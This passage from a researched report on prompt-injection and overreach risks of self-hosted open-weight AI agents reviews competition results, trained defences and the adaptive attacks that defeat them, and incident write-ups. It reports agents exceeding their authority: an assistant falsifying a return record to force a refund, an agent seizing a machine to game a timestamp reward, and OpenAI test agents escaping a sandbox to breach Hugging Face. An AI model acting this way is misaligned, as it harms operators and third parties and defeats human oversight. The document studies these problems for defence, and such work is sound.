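| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning off | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning on | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

The replay is somewhat unfair to the weaker models because it includes attacks that had already worked on them. But only 276 of the attacks had already worked on Qwen, so they could account for at most 10 of the 53 percentage points in Qwen's score.

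Dziemian and colleagues conclude that open-weight models were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families, and that a model's family and training affected its robustness more than its general ability did. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors, and Anthropic proposed the competition. But participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't have deliberately favored one company's models.

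In the replay, attacks also transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. An attacker who practises on a downloaded copy of Qwen therefore gains little against Claude. If the retailer runs Qwen, however, the attacker can practise on the same model the retailer uses. An attack developed against Claude through a rented account may also work on the retailer's model.

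The organisers privately gave developers of closed models the attacks that had succeeded on their models, but published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen and on no closed model. Operators can use the published attacks to test their own agents, but attackers can read them too.

Of 27 attack strategies, imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest average success rate. This fits the earlier finding that models distinguish speakers partly by writing style. One family of nearly identical texts that presented the conversation as a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses in instruction-following that many models share.

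Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Training a model to rank or ignore instructions

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Tool results rank lowest, so the model should follow the employee's request and the retailer's system prompt over the false note in the toaster email. Deep and colleagues instead tested a ranking written only into the prompt, which eventually failed.

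SecAlign, a method from researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, gives documents no authority at all. It puts untrusted text in a separate role and trains the model never to follow instructions there. In a typical training example, the user asks for an omelette recipe, and someone has added a question about the history of yoga to the data. The preferred reply, *y*₊, gives the recipe, while the rejected reply, *y*₋, answers the question about yoga. Training adjusts the model π to make this quantity as small as possible:

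−log σ( β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the request together with the altered data, π₀ is the model before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how close π stays to π₀. The quantity falls as π makes the recipe more likely, and the answer about yoga less likely, than they were under π₀.

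A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained with the original SecAlign method resisted every attack in AgentDojo but completed only 6.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.8% before the training. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) attributes much of this drop to the training examples, which always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data. The model therefore learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's input may be the user's request.

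The improved method, also called Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the injections at the beginning. It also trains the model on replies the model itself wrote, instead of replies from an older model. The table shows AgentDojo results for fixed attacks, which were not adapted to each model.

| Model | Weights | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 59.8% | 14.7% |
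| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | Open | 84.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 89.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | Open | 87.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 79.4% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 80.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 63.9% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 92.8% | 2.3% |

Training cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen by more than 90% with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks, and the weights stayed open. Two of the closed models did worse than Llama did before training, though the comparison isn't exact because the closed models may have additional defences around them. Llama was the only model that completed many more tasks after training, which seems to have stopped it from getting stuck in loops or failing to produce a tool call.

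GPT-5's near-perfect score doesn't carry over to every kind of task. On SEP, a test that puts an extra instruction into text the model is only supposed to process, injections succeeded 52.6% of the time against GPT-5 and 4.0% of the time against the Llama model with Meta-SecAlign. The retailer should test the kind of work its own assistant does, since a model may refuse to make a hostile tool call but still produce a summary distorted by a hostile email.

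Meta-SecAlign's scores also depend on how researchers set up the test. Meta-SecAlign's developers measured a 0.5% attack success rate on another benchmark, InjecAgent. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports 5% for the same model when it used its normal format for tool calls. The 0.5% figure came from an older text format, in which 90% to 95% of the model's outputs were invalid. An invalid tool call can't carry out an attack, so the lower rate was probably due partly to the model's failure to use the tools.

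The defence also has a gap in longer conversations. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested injected instructions that tell the model to wait for a later message before acting. The 70B Meta-SecAlign model never followed an injection immediately, but it carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones on the next turn. By then the hostile text was part of the conversation history, and a harmless message from the user triggered it. At the retailer, an employee might ask the assistant to read the toaster email in one message and to process the day's refunds in the next.

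The retailer could use Meta-SecAlign, because its developers have released defended models under commercial licences. The defence is in the weights, so it would not slow the retailer's server. The retailer would need to test the model again after fine-tuning it on support tickets, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals and might weaken this defence too.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

These defences do much worse against an attacker who revises each injection based on how the model responded to the last one. When *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used a search program to do this, the AgentDojo attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. *PISmith* (2026) trained a separate model to write injections. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, that model's attacks succeeded against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign 87% of the time on the first try and 100% of the time within ten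 tries.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. In the *PISmith* tests, three search methods succeeded 11% to 21% of the time against the same model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports an average success rate of 12.5% for six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo against a small Qwen model with Meta-SecAlign, and 2.9% with the paper's own defence. Low success rates for some adaptive attacks are weak evidence of safety when another has reached 96%.

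As with jailbreaks, open weights let an attacker test injections in private, here on an imitation of the retailer's inbox, and use the model's gradients to search for ones that work. Injections found by gradient search succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70B Meta-SecAlign model in its developers' own tests, compared with 98.1% against undefended Llama.

SecPO, which Berkeley researchers introduced in October 2026, is the most promising of these trained defences so far. It makes two changes to Meta-SecAlign. The first is to replace *x* with the clean input wherever π₀, the old model, appears in the formula. The old model often follows injected instructions, so keeping the new model close to it preserves some of the weakness. SecPO instead compares the new model with what the old one would have done had the document been clean.

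The second change is to train on much stronger attacks. For each training example, a program searches up to 240 injections and keeps the most effective one. Chen and colleagues gave an adaptive attacker 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task. At least one attempt succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign, but on only 8.8% against Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO. The defended Qwen model did about as well as the original on nine tests of ordinary ability. It was also as secure as GPT-5.5, a far larger closed model with several defences of its own.

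An open-weight model can evidently resist injection well, at least in this test. For their main results, however, the researchers assume that the attacker can't use the model's weights, which they have published. They argue that a filter can easily catch gradient attacks because these produce unreadable text, and they also report better resistance to GCG. But Tan and colleagues' more readable jailbreak texts got past such a filter. Someone should test SecPO against a similar method before an operator relies on it.

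### Injections in real products

In November 2026, two researchers at Depi, a software supply-chain security company, described using prompt injection to reach the release process for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI had set up Codex to read new issues on its public code repository and suggest labels for them. Anyone can open an issue there, so an attacker could write text that the agent would read.

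*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an injection that got the agent to run code inside its sandbox. Worty and Madder then escaped the sandbox, took secrets from the computer's memory and tampered with stored build files. By the end they could control what OpenAI published in its official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month. They reported the problem, and OpenAI allowed them to disclose it.

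After the injection, the attack exploited ordinary weaknesses in software and permissions. An open-weight model in the same position would have allowed the same attack if it had obeyed the injected text. A job that suggests labels doesn't need to run code or share a machine with valuable secrets, so tighter permissions could have contained the attack whichever model OpenAI used.

Attackers have exploited the same weakness in practice. Chen and colleagues mention an incident in which someone put instructions in the title of a GitHub issue, and a coding agent that read the title ran the attacker's code. Security researcher Johann Rehberger has also published injection attacks on Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin, all commercial products whose makers build or rent closed models.

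These cases show that prompt injection doesn't depend on open weights, but not which kind of deployment it affects more often. Researchers tend to test well-known products, and a retailer that lost money to a malicious email would have little reason to disclose it.

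## Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

An agent overreaches when it exceeds its authority without an attacker prompting it. For example, the retailer's assistant could issue an unauthorised refund even if every email in the inbox came from an honest sender.

### How an assistant comes to overreach

Suppose a manager tells the assistant to "clear the overnight complaints". One is from a customer who received a cracked kettle and hasn't sent it back yet. The refund code rejects the request because there is no record of a return. The assistant can edit order records because it sometimes has to correct an address. It marks the kettle as returned and requests the refund again, and the code issues it.

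This failure required three conditions. The assistant had permission to edit return records, which it didn't need for answering complaints. The manager didn't rule out editing them, because it didn't occur to the manager to mention them. And the model treated the missing return as an obstacle to get around, whereas an employee would have seen it as a reason not to pay. The check in the refund code was sensible, but it relied on a record that the assistant could write.

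Training can encourage the third of these. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and the grader often checks only the result. If the permitted route works 60% of the time and a forbidden shortcut works 90% of the time, such a grader will reward the shortcut more often. OpenAI found a case like this in its training records. An agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gained full control of the machine, changed the timestamp and received the reward.

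An agent can also exceed its authority when its task sounds clear but some limits are unstated. In a test by UK AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had permission to attack only a simulated network. It also had open internet access but no instructions about how it could use it. According to OpenAI's account of third-party cyber evaluations, the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the network. In one, it reused an access token that another lab's agent had left publicly visible. UK AISI considers the missing instructions a possible contributing cause.

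### How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

All three ingredients were present in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets vulnerable software and must retrieve a secret string, or flag, to prove that its attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters it uses in its products. It had also made them less likely to refuse cyberattack tasks, according to Elastic, which sells security software.

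The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could all reach a shared service that supplied software packages. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service.

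| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 June | Agents in a test gain administrator access to the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
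| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
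| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, with some help from GLM-5.2. They date from 9 to 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Most of the actions failed. One Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

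The agents took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging platform. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also edited a private repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the proposal was closed before anything reached production. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets and had verified that its published software packages were clean.

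The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test. Network restrictions kept the agents out of Hugging Face's main production database, and they reached a smaller internal database instead, according to *Hugging Face Breach*, by the security vendor SOC Prime. OpenAI had first said that the agents breached the production database.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the package service and about 700 joined the attack. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so a clearer instruction might have made little difference to them, although it might have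 helped in the UK AISI test.

The agents also did not need the attack, even to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could have submitted correct answers. They held back because they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained each flag, though OpenAI had never switched on such a check. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this supposed check worked.

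OpenAI later found that the agents' tendency to compromise other systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the system prompt and surrounding software from its products. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that its products were safer than its tests. The result still matters for self-hosting, because operators have to supply their own system prompt and software. A company that downloads a model and gives it tools and a one-line prompt may have a setup closer to the test than to OpenAI's products.

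### Measured overreach in open-weight agents

Researchers have only recently begun to measure overreach separately from prompt injection. Three benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 include open-weight models such as Qwen and GLM, but none includes DeepSeek, Kimi or gpt-oss. *SudoBench* (2026), another test of authorisation, includes Kimi K2.6, but reports that model's results under attacks such as indirect prompt injection.

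Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. In their example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs, but searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The researchers sort such oversteps into four kinds. The table applies them to the retailer and shows how often two of the models overstepped in each way, as a share of tasks.

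| Kind of overstep | What it might look like at the retailer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | Qwen3.6-35B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Reading a customer's whole order history to answer a question about delivery | 54.2% | 57.4% |
| Tool | Using the refund function when asked only for a summary | 18.7% | 18.9% |
| Scope | Rewriting the returns policy after finding a mistake in it | 16.2% | 23.0% |
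| Time | Continuing to email a customer after the complaint is closed | 20.1% | 22.2% |

Across all four kinds, Claude overstepped in 57.1% of runs, and five Qwen models did so in 43.4% to 60.5%. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers built an incentive to overstep into every task. They also kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs with Qwen3.6-35B and Llama 3.3 70B included a forbidden shortcut. Llama rarely took one in the main test, so this filter probably selected tasks on which Qwen3.6-35B in particular tends to overstep, which may partly explain why it had the highest rate.

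The oversteps were mostly avoidable. On 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one model finished without crossing a boundary. The remaining tasks may be harder to judge fairly. Human reviewers found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of a sample of 20 tasks.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. They tested GLM 5.3 and three closed models on each task, using three agent programs and two levels of reasoning effort. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Across the combinations of model, agent program and reasoning effort, the rate ranged from 10.5% for one using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

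Some of these tasks contained an injection, so the 19.2% doesn't measure overreach alone. But in 87 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in the source of the pressure, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious injections. An operator who tests an assistant only with hostile emails could therefore miss the more common problem.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Consulting the user may have prevented some oversteps, though agents that do so may also be more careful in other ways. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%.

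*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) has a harsher design, with 30 security tasks that can't be completed without breaking a stated rule. An agent that respects the rule has to give up. In one task, the agent logs in to a helpdesk as an ordinary analyst and has to check whether that account can read a code in a restricted ticket. The instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket. The analyst's account can't open the restricted ticket, but a hidden function lets the agent assign the ticket to itself and read the code. A support assistant might face the same choice with a complaint that belongs to another department.

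The researchers first ran each task without the rule, to see what the model could do, and then with it.

| Model | Weights | Tasks completed without the rule | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 81.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 71.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 54.4% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 54.4% | 35.0% |
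| GPT-5.4 Mini | Closed | 44.4% | 39.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | Open | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 12.2% | 24.4% |

The rates in the last column are probably somewhat too high. When an agent didn't hand in a flag, another model judged whether it had broken the rule. A human expert checked 50 runs the judge had marked as violations and confirmed only 36, but found no violations in 50 runs the judge had cleared. The task design also raises the rates, because real work usually offers some permitted way to finish. Writing the rule as a formal document rather than a casual message made no consistent difference, so the retailer would probably gain little from rewriting its system prompt in legal language.

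### Why the public cases involve closed models

The July agents all ran on closed models. In September, OpenAI published six more reports, describing models that used leaked API keys (passwords that programs use to reach online services), uploaded data publicly and bypassed network limits (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*). Someone who read only the news could conclude that closed models overreach more than open-weight ones.

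The benchmarks don't support that conclusion. Claude's rate fell within Qwen's range in Cao and colleagues' test, while GLM had the worst result in Zhang, Li and colleagues' test. In ScopeBench, GLM-5.2 broke the rule less often than the equally capable Claude Haiku 4.5, though with only 30 tasks the difference could be chance. The gap between the two Claude models at the top of the ScopeBench table is much larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and Haiku 4.5.

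The number of published cases depends on more than how often agents overreach:

published cases = runs × overreach rate × chance that someone notices × chance that they publish

Suppose agents overreach equally often everywhere, and a large developer notices and publishes one case in ten, while self-hosting companies publish one in 10,000. For the same number of runs, the developer would appear a thousand times worse. (Those figures are invented, because nobody has measured the last two terms for either group.)

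Detecting this behavior takes effort even for a company with OpenAI's resources. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, when Hugging Face had already disclosed it. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 agent transcripts and roughly $400,000 of computing credits, and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Krol, commenting on Hugging Face's account, guessed that most companies running agents would have no timeline, only a sense that "something odd happened in July". That guess seems fair for a retailer that keeps its chat logs for 30 days.

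Developers don't always publish what they notice, either. In September, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The six reports came out later that month with a new framework for disclosing such incidents.

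The framework is voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. The European Union's code for AI providers gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report other serious harm. But those reports go to the authorities, not the public, and the code doesn't clearly cover misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

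A self-hosted agent is even less likely to leave a public record. The model's developer can't see what happens on the retailer's server, and the retailer doesn't have to tell them. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the victim. If the retailer's assistant marks a kettle as returned that was never sent back, the customer is pleased and the accounts balance, so the only sign of trouble is that the kettle isn't in the warehouse.

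### Whether a weaker model is safer

A more capable agent can do more damage when it exceeds its authority. Breaking into Hugging Face required finding new software flaws and combining them, and a weaker model attempting this would probably have failed. This might be a reason to prefer a less capable open-weight model for now.

Cao and colleagues found that models which completed more tasks generally overstepped more often too. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed just 26.9% of its tasks, which probably explains much of the low rate. Models with mid-range completion rates did better at finishing tasks without overstepping. Ministral 3 14B did so in 62.7% of its runs, compared with 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed more tasks in total but overstepped in most of its runs.

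The other two benchmarks don't show the same pattern. In the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, completing more tasks was unrelated to overstepping, and in ScopeBench the most capable model broke the rule less than half as often as the second most capable. Differences in training may explain how often models overstep better than ability does. The unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on METR's team, estimates in a summary of the investigation that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

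A less capable model reduces the risk that the retailer's assistant will break out of its server, at least until open-weight models catch up. It does much less to prevent a wrongful refund, because any model that can handle complaints can also edit a return record and call the refund function.

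## Whether an operator's own controls can make up the difference

The retailer can't rely on any model, strong or weak, to refuse every wrongful refund, so it needs controls around the model. Filters check the assistant's input and output for problems, while limits restrict what it can do regardless of its input. Microsoft and NVIDIA's view that risk depends on the deployment assumes that such controls work about as well as a provider's. Maor and Montgomery doubt that operators will pay for them.

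### How guard models screen text

A guard model is usually a small language model trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It reads a customer's message, or the message together with the reply, and labels it "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category of harm. The application can then block the text, log it or refer it to a person. Checking the input stops a harmful request before the main model processes it. Checking the output can also catch a harmful reply to a request that looked innocent, but the application has to hold the reply back until the check finishes or cut it off partway through.

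Meta's Llama Guard pioneered this approach in 2023, according to *Defensive M2S* (2026). *TRACE* (2026) lists guard models including Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion) and YuFeng-XGuard, which came out this year. Anyone can download these from Hugging Face. Of the three, only XGuard accepts categories of harm that the operator defines. The retailer would need to define one for excessive refunds, because standard lists leave them out.

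*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells filters. Some of the filters were purpose-built, and others were general models that the researchers asked to judge the text.

| Filter | What it looked for | Caught | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmful requests | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b, asked to judge | Harmful requests | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
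| Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmful replies | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s |
| Lakera Guard | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s |
| Lakera Guard | Prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s |
| PIGuard | Prompt injections | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s |

Qwen3Guard's two false-positive rates of zero were each measured on 300 plainly harmless examples. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of such text would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Real customers' messages are also harder to classify, since some harmless ones mention danger, such as a complaint that a toaster nearly killed the customer.

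Lakera Guard's 81.9% false-alarm rate partly reflects how the researchers defined a false alarm. They disguised harmless requests with jailbreak techniques, such as role-play or scrambled spelling, and counted every flag on them as an error. A shop might still want to know when a customer writes a cooking question in code. Every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than a quarter of these requests. General models did better, and GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of the jailbreaks while flagging 12.5% of the harmless requests. Of the 19 filters tested on jailbreaks, 17 missed more than half of those that used words drawn with keyboard characters.

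The benchmark left out gradient-based attacks, real traffic, and multi-turn conversations, which worked best in Cisco's attacks on open-weight models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested five lightweight defences around ten open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts that buried the request in a chain of reasoning consistently got past them.

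### False alarms in a million requests

A filter's accuracy means little without knowing how rare attacks are. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are attacks, and that a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It stops 950 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms. In general, if *r* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, the share of flags that are real attacks is

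*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Here that comes to 950 out of 10,940, or 8.7%. More than nine flags in ten would point at an honest customer.

Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, so it would reach a million in under two weeks and produce roughly 800 false alarms a day at these rates. If the filter blocks what it flags, it would annoy about 800 guests and hosts a day. A small shop with 1,000 messages a day would get about ten false alarms and one real attack, few enough for an employee to review.

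Cutting false alarms helps far more than catching the last few attacks. With a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.1%, the same filter raises 999 false alarms, and about half its flags are real attacks. Raising the detection rate *d* from 95% to 99% without changing *f* would stop 40 more attacks but would not reduce false alarms.

An operator can also have a slower, more accurate filter recheck whatever the fast one flags. If the second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 902 attacks and 100 false alarms would remain flagged. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because filters trained on similar examples tend to misclassify the same messages.

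The 95% figure also applies only to the kinds of attack used to test the filter. Attackers can learn from the 50 that get through when they write the next thousand.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 study whose attack on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, tested 12 published defences. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used a program that repeatedly proposed attacks, tried them, scored the results and revised the best attacks. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

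| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised safety text to the prompt | Up to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | Train the model to resist | 96% to 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen the text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
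| PIGuard | Screens the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Above 80%, measured as accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Many of the injections that got past the detectors looked like ordinary office notes, such as a company record-keeping policy. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag real notes. Stacking several detectors didn't solve this. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that, on a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario.

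The attackers had advantages that the retailer's customers lack. They could spend a great deal of computing power, and the search program received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. But three of the four detectors are public, so an attacker who guesses which one the retailer uses can run it at home and read the score there. A popular open guard model gives attackers the same chance to rehearse as a popular open-weight model does. (The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who are presumably most of the people trying to cheat a kitchen shop.)

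Later studies tested weaker attackers. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker learned only whether an injection had worked and had six rounds to improve it. A customer who emails a false refund note can learn the same thing from whether the money arrives. On an agent built with GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed injection, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports a similar gap on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged over several defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive one 41.8%.

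Newer models haven't closed the gap either. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was the closed-weight Gemini 4 Argon, and it resisted only 66% of attacks at the largest attack budget.

Ma and colleagues also found that the wording of the user's request affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard in place, adapted injections succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had spelled out the action and its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, though only 24 test cases were of the second kind. A manager who types "clear the overnight complaints" is close to the second case and runs a much higher risk than an employee who names the order and the amount to refund.

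All 12 defences in the October 2025 study are designed to recognise hostile text or get the model to ignore it. None restricts what the agent can do, so their failure is weak evidence about whether limiting an agent's permissions works.

### Classifiers that read internal activity

An operator who holds the weights can watch the model's internal activity as well as its words. The simplest such monitor is a linear probe. At each token *t*, it takes the model's internal state, *h*_t, and calculates

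*p*_t = σ(*w* · *h*_t + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are values that the probe learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability that the text is harmful. Computing this takes a few thousand multiplications, whereas a guard model processes the whole text again with billions of parameters. The probe can therefore score every token and stop a reply partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's version, which averages the scores over consecutive tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole reply flagged as harmful.

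Providers of closed models also use probes, which read a model's internal activations. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes detected high-stakes interactions and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read text. An operator with open weights can therefore copy a monitor that a provider may already run. *PGuard* (2026) describes such a monitor for Qwen models with 8 to 122 billion parameters, sizes that companies host.

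Probes have drawbacks that explain why few operators run them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that probes alone are less accurate than classifiers built from language models, so developers often have a classifier recheck what a probe flags. Probes are also practical only if someone builds them into the inference engine. The researchers improved accuracy with a small network that tracks the model's internal activity over time, and trained it partly on records from real deployments. A retailer's own chat logs probably contain few labelled attacks.

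A monitor that works in the laboratory can fail badly on real traffic. Sheta, Masoudi and their co-authors tested a related detector, which reads gradients and so also requires the weights, on Llama 3.1 8B with 537 human-written jailbreak conversations. They measured how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation; guessing would give 50%. The figure was 98% against model-generated harmless chats but 76% against real users' chats. The alarm threshold that had suited the generated chats flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones, which would mean about 900,000 false alarms in the example of a million requests.

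The probe did no better than chance at detecting successful attacks that escalated in small steps, and it was nearly useless on a Qwen model. An operator who wants a monitor like this should set its threshold using real conversations with its own model, and set it again after fine-tuning. The operator's probe has one advantage over a public guard model: attackers can't download it. They could train an imitation on the public base model, but they would have to guess which examples the operator used to train the original.

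### Limits that don't depend on the model

Limits on what the assistant can do don't depend on telling good text from bad. The oldest is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The retailer therefore has to decide what the assistant may do with each tool, and sometimes with each field. An assistant that corrects addresses needs write access to an order's address field, but not to the field that records a return.

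Software like Progent can enforce such rules by checking every tool call against a list of what the agent may do for the current task. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it on a self-hosted open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent cut the success rate of injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to beat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers call this a single small test with one attack template, and a stronger attacker might still succeed.

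CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further and keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it combines an older idea of Simon Willison's, two separate models, with a system for tracking where data came from. Applied to the retailer's inbox, it would work like this:

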